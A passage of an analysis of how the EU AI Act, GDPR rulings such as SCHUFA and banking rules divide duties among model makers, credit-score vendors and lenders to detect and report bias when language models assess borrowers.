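The main rule for model makers, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires them to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to firms that want to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Regulators are entitled to more information about a model than lenders are. The documentation for regulators must cover the maker's methods for detecting identifiable biases, where applicable. The minimum information for lenders and other firms that build on the model includes the origin of the training data and how the maker filtered them, but not those methods. It must, however, give these firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A maker that knew its model misread foreign names could hardly leave that out, but it has no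 duty to check for the problem.

Makers of open-source models do not have to produce either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the leading models probably exceed. Makers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

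Lending bias could count as a systemic risk. The Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights that spreads at scale through the supply chain, and its preamble mentions discrimination. But the code of practice that makers can follow to show compliance lists only four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but a maker could reasonably conclude that a gap of a few percentage points in loan approval rates is not systemic.

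A paragraph in the 2026 amendments allows makers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but explicitly does not oblige them to.

### What the provider of a credit score must do

From December 2027, the provider must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people lenders will assess with the system. The provider must also choose metrics and thresholds before testing, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and monitor the system after release. The Act sets no minimum AIR and does not require a search for a less discriminatory alternative. The provider of a credit score checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

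It is unclear how far the data rules apply to a base model's training data. If the provider develops a system without training a model, the rules cover only the test data. A lender that only writes a prompt could argue that it trains nothing, so it need not examine the data behind the base model. A regulator could answer that the system still contains a trained model. The lender would then be responsible for the quality of data it has never seen. The lender's reading is more practical, but it leaves nobody with a duty to examine how the base model's training data affect lending.

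Testing by ethnicity is also harder than in the United States, because EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion and health, though not sex or age. The provider may use specially protected data to look for bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Because paired tests use invented applications, the provider would have to explain why those tests are not enough. It could point out that they miss gaps caused by income or credit history.

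The provider must not give anyone else access to these data. A vendor that finds a gap between ethnic groups therefore cannot send the model maker its applicants' files labelled by ethnicity, and lenders cannot pool such files to detect a small effect. They could still share totals that don't identify anyone.

The forthcoming standards may not make the permission easier to use. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport says the group he leads did not standardise an earlier version because it was "a conditional permission, not a requirement", and because the group lacked the expertise to define terms such as "strictly necessary".

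An AI assistant that reads bank statements may be exempt from the Act's high-risk rules. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment, unless they profile people. Copying a salary from a payslip is procedural. Labelling a driver's income "unstable" is profiling because it evaluates the driver's economic situation. Flagging a deposit as foreign falls between the two. Having an underwriter make the final decision would not exempt the assistant, because human involvement does not change a system's classification under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes.

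### What the lender must do, and how this fits banking law

A lender that uses someone else's credit-scoring system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and check that any data the lender controls are relevant and representative. Before first using the system, the lender must assess which groups it could harm and set out what to do if that happens. The lender must also monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system endangers people's rights, stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

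The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, compared the Act with banking law. In November 2025 it reported that it had found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow. It planned to spend 2026 and 2027 promoting a common approach among supervisors. The EBA had already told banks, in its 2020 lending guidelines, to have procedures for detecting and preventing bias in automated credit assessments.

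The two sets of rules do not contradict each other, but they can still leave gaps. Banking law, too, regulates the bank rather than the maker of the base model, so adding it to the Act creates no duty to test that model. A bank can meet the Act's monitoring duty by following banking rules on internal governance, but if its existing controls mainly track credit losses, they may not cover harm to applicants, just as the US guidance on models does not.

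### Cooperation between suppliers

How much help a lender can demand depends on what it buys. If it builds a system on a base model, *Article 25* of the Act requires it and the model's maker to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the lender needs to comply. Makers of open-source general-purpose models are not exempt from this duty, although it is hard to see how it would work for a lender that only downloads the weights.

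If the lender instead uses a finished product, such as a general-purpose chatbot, to assess borrowers, the lender becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier must then disclose known limitations and failures and allow targeted access for testing. But if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system, it has no such duty, and the lender must still meet every requirement without its help.

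A supplier cannot necessarily avoid the high-risk rules just by banning high-risk uses in its terms of service. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Commission's draft guidelines as requiring suppliers to exclude those uses clearly and consistently in all relevant documents. A supplier that advertised its chatbot for credit scoring but banned that use in its terms could count as the provider of a high-risk system.

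The European Union also added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for suppliers that break these cooperation rules once they apply. Until December 2027, a lender's access to a base model depends on its contract and on the information the maker must provide to firms that build on it.

### One flaw followed through the chain

Suppose a base model flags deposits as foreign when the sender's name is in Arabic script. A vendor uses the model in a credit score and sells the score to a lender, which asks the affected applicants for more paperwork. Assume the high-risk rules apply.

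| | Must it look for the flaw? | When would it notice? | Whom must it tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | No | If it tests names in several scripts | Firms building on the model, if it knows |
| Vendor | Yes, in its own system | If its test files contain such deposits | Its customers and, in serious cases, the authorities |
| Lender | It must monitor the system | If it records who gets extra requests and who gives up | The vendor and the authorities |

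The vendor has the clearest duty to look for inherited flaws, but the lender is more likely to see real cases. If the vendor finds that a flaw has caused unlawful discrimination, it must report this as a serious incident, normally within 15 days. An equality body can ask the authorities for the vendor's documents if it needs them for its work.

No one has to tell the model's maker about a flaw, though only the maker can retrain the model. If the model poses systemic risk, the maker must report serious incidents, but it can report only those it learns of. The vendor also doesn't have to warn other vendors that use the same model. The authorities might connect the cases, but national financial supervisors generally oversee banks' systems, while the AI Office oversees the models.

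The vendor can complain to the AI Office about the maker through the procedure in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). But the vendor must allege that the maker broke a rule for general-purpose models. A model's misreading of Arabic names does not by itself break one, though withholding a known limitation might. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, but it has no duty to test how the model treats borrowers.

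### SCHUFA and the right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts significant decisions about people that rely solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

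The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection, because otherwise the bank would owe the applicant an explanation that only the credit agency could give, and the agency would have no duty to give it. The Court also listed safeguards that apply to such decisions, including statistical methods that reduce errors and prevent discriminatory effects.

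*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually used to obtain her result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides what the person may see.

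A lender that uses a language model could produce this kind of explanation by changing one fact in the file and running the model again. This would be more reliable than asking the model for its reasons, which often omit what changed the decision. But an explanation of one decision cannot show a gap between groups, and it will not reveal that a sender's name mattered if the lender changes only income and debt.

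Neither judgment is likely to apply to the maker of a base model in an ordinary case. The duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. SCHUFA designed its own score and calculated it from its own records. A lender that writes a prompt and sends an application to a base model decides what the model should assess, so the lender is normally the controller and the maker only processes the data on the lender's behalf. If the lender runs the model itself from downloaded weights, the maker does not handle the applicant's data. A vendor that turns the model's answers into a credit score is in a position much closer to SCHUFA's, and the maker would be too if it sold its own score.

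### Test at the use or test the model?

While the EU was negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy argued for regulating the uses of AI. In a joint paper of November 2023, they said the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. They wanted makers of base models to publish information about those models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

The experiments on lending partly support them. In Cook and Kazinnik's tests, adding financial details to the prompt reversed one model's racial gap, so a maker's test with a different prompt could have misled a lender. Makers also do not know who got a loan or repaid it.

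The AI Now Institute, a US research group, took the opposite view in an April 2023 policy brief that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and dozens of others signed. It argued that regulation must cover the development of general-purpose models as well as their uses, because developers make choices about data and design that later users cannot undo. It also warned against letting developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The Act now partly allows this.

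Upstream testing would also avoid repeated work. To show that a model misreads fewer than 1% of deposits from senders with Arabic names, a tester needs about 300 files that the model reads without error. If preparing those files costs €3,000, a hundred lenders testing separately would spend €300,000 to learn roughly the same thing, and most would probably not try.

In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), the legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer proposed directing most rules at high-risk uses but applying some non-discrimination duties to the model's developer, since bias can originate in the training data. The Act follows their proposal on high-risk uses more closely than their proposal on developers' duties.

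Some tasks are better tested in the model itself and others in the lender's finished system. A model maker could test whether its model correctly identifies deposits from abroad, because the right answer doesn't depend on a lender's credit policy. It could run this test once for each version of the model and publish the error rates by language and script. The decision to approve an applicant also depends on the lender's prompt, cut-off and customers, which only a test of the finished system can cover.

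Makers could object that hospitals, schools and employers would all ask for similar tests. A narrower duty would cover only the tasks a maker advertises its model for. A company that promotes its model for reading bank statements can reasonably be expected to check whether the model reads them equally well for everyone.
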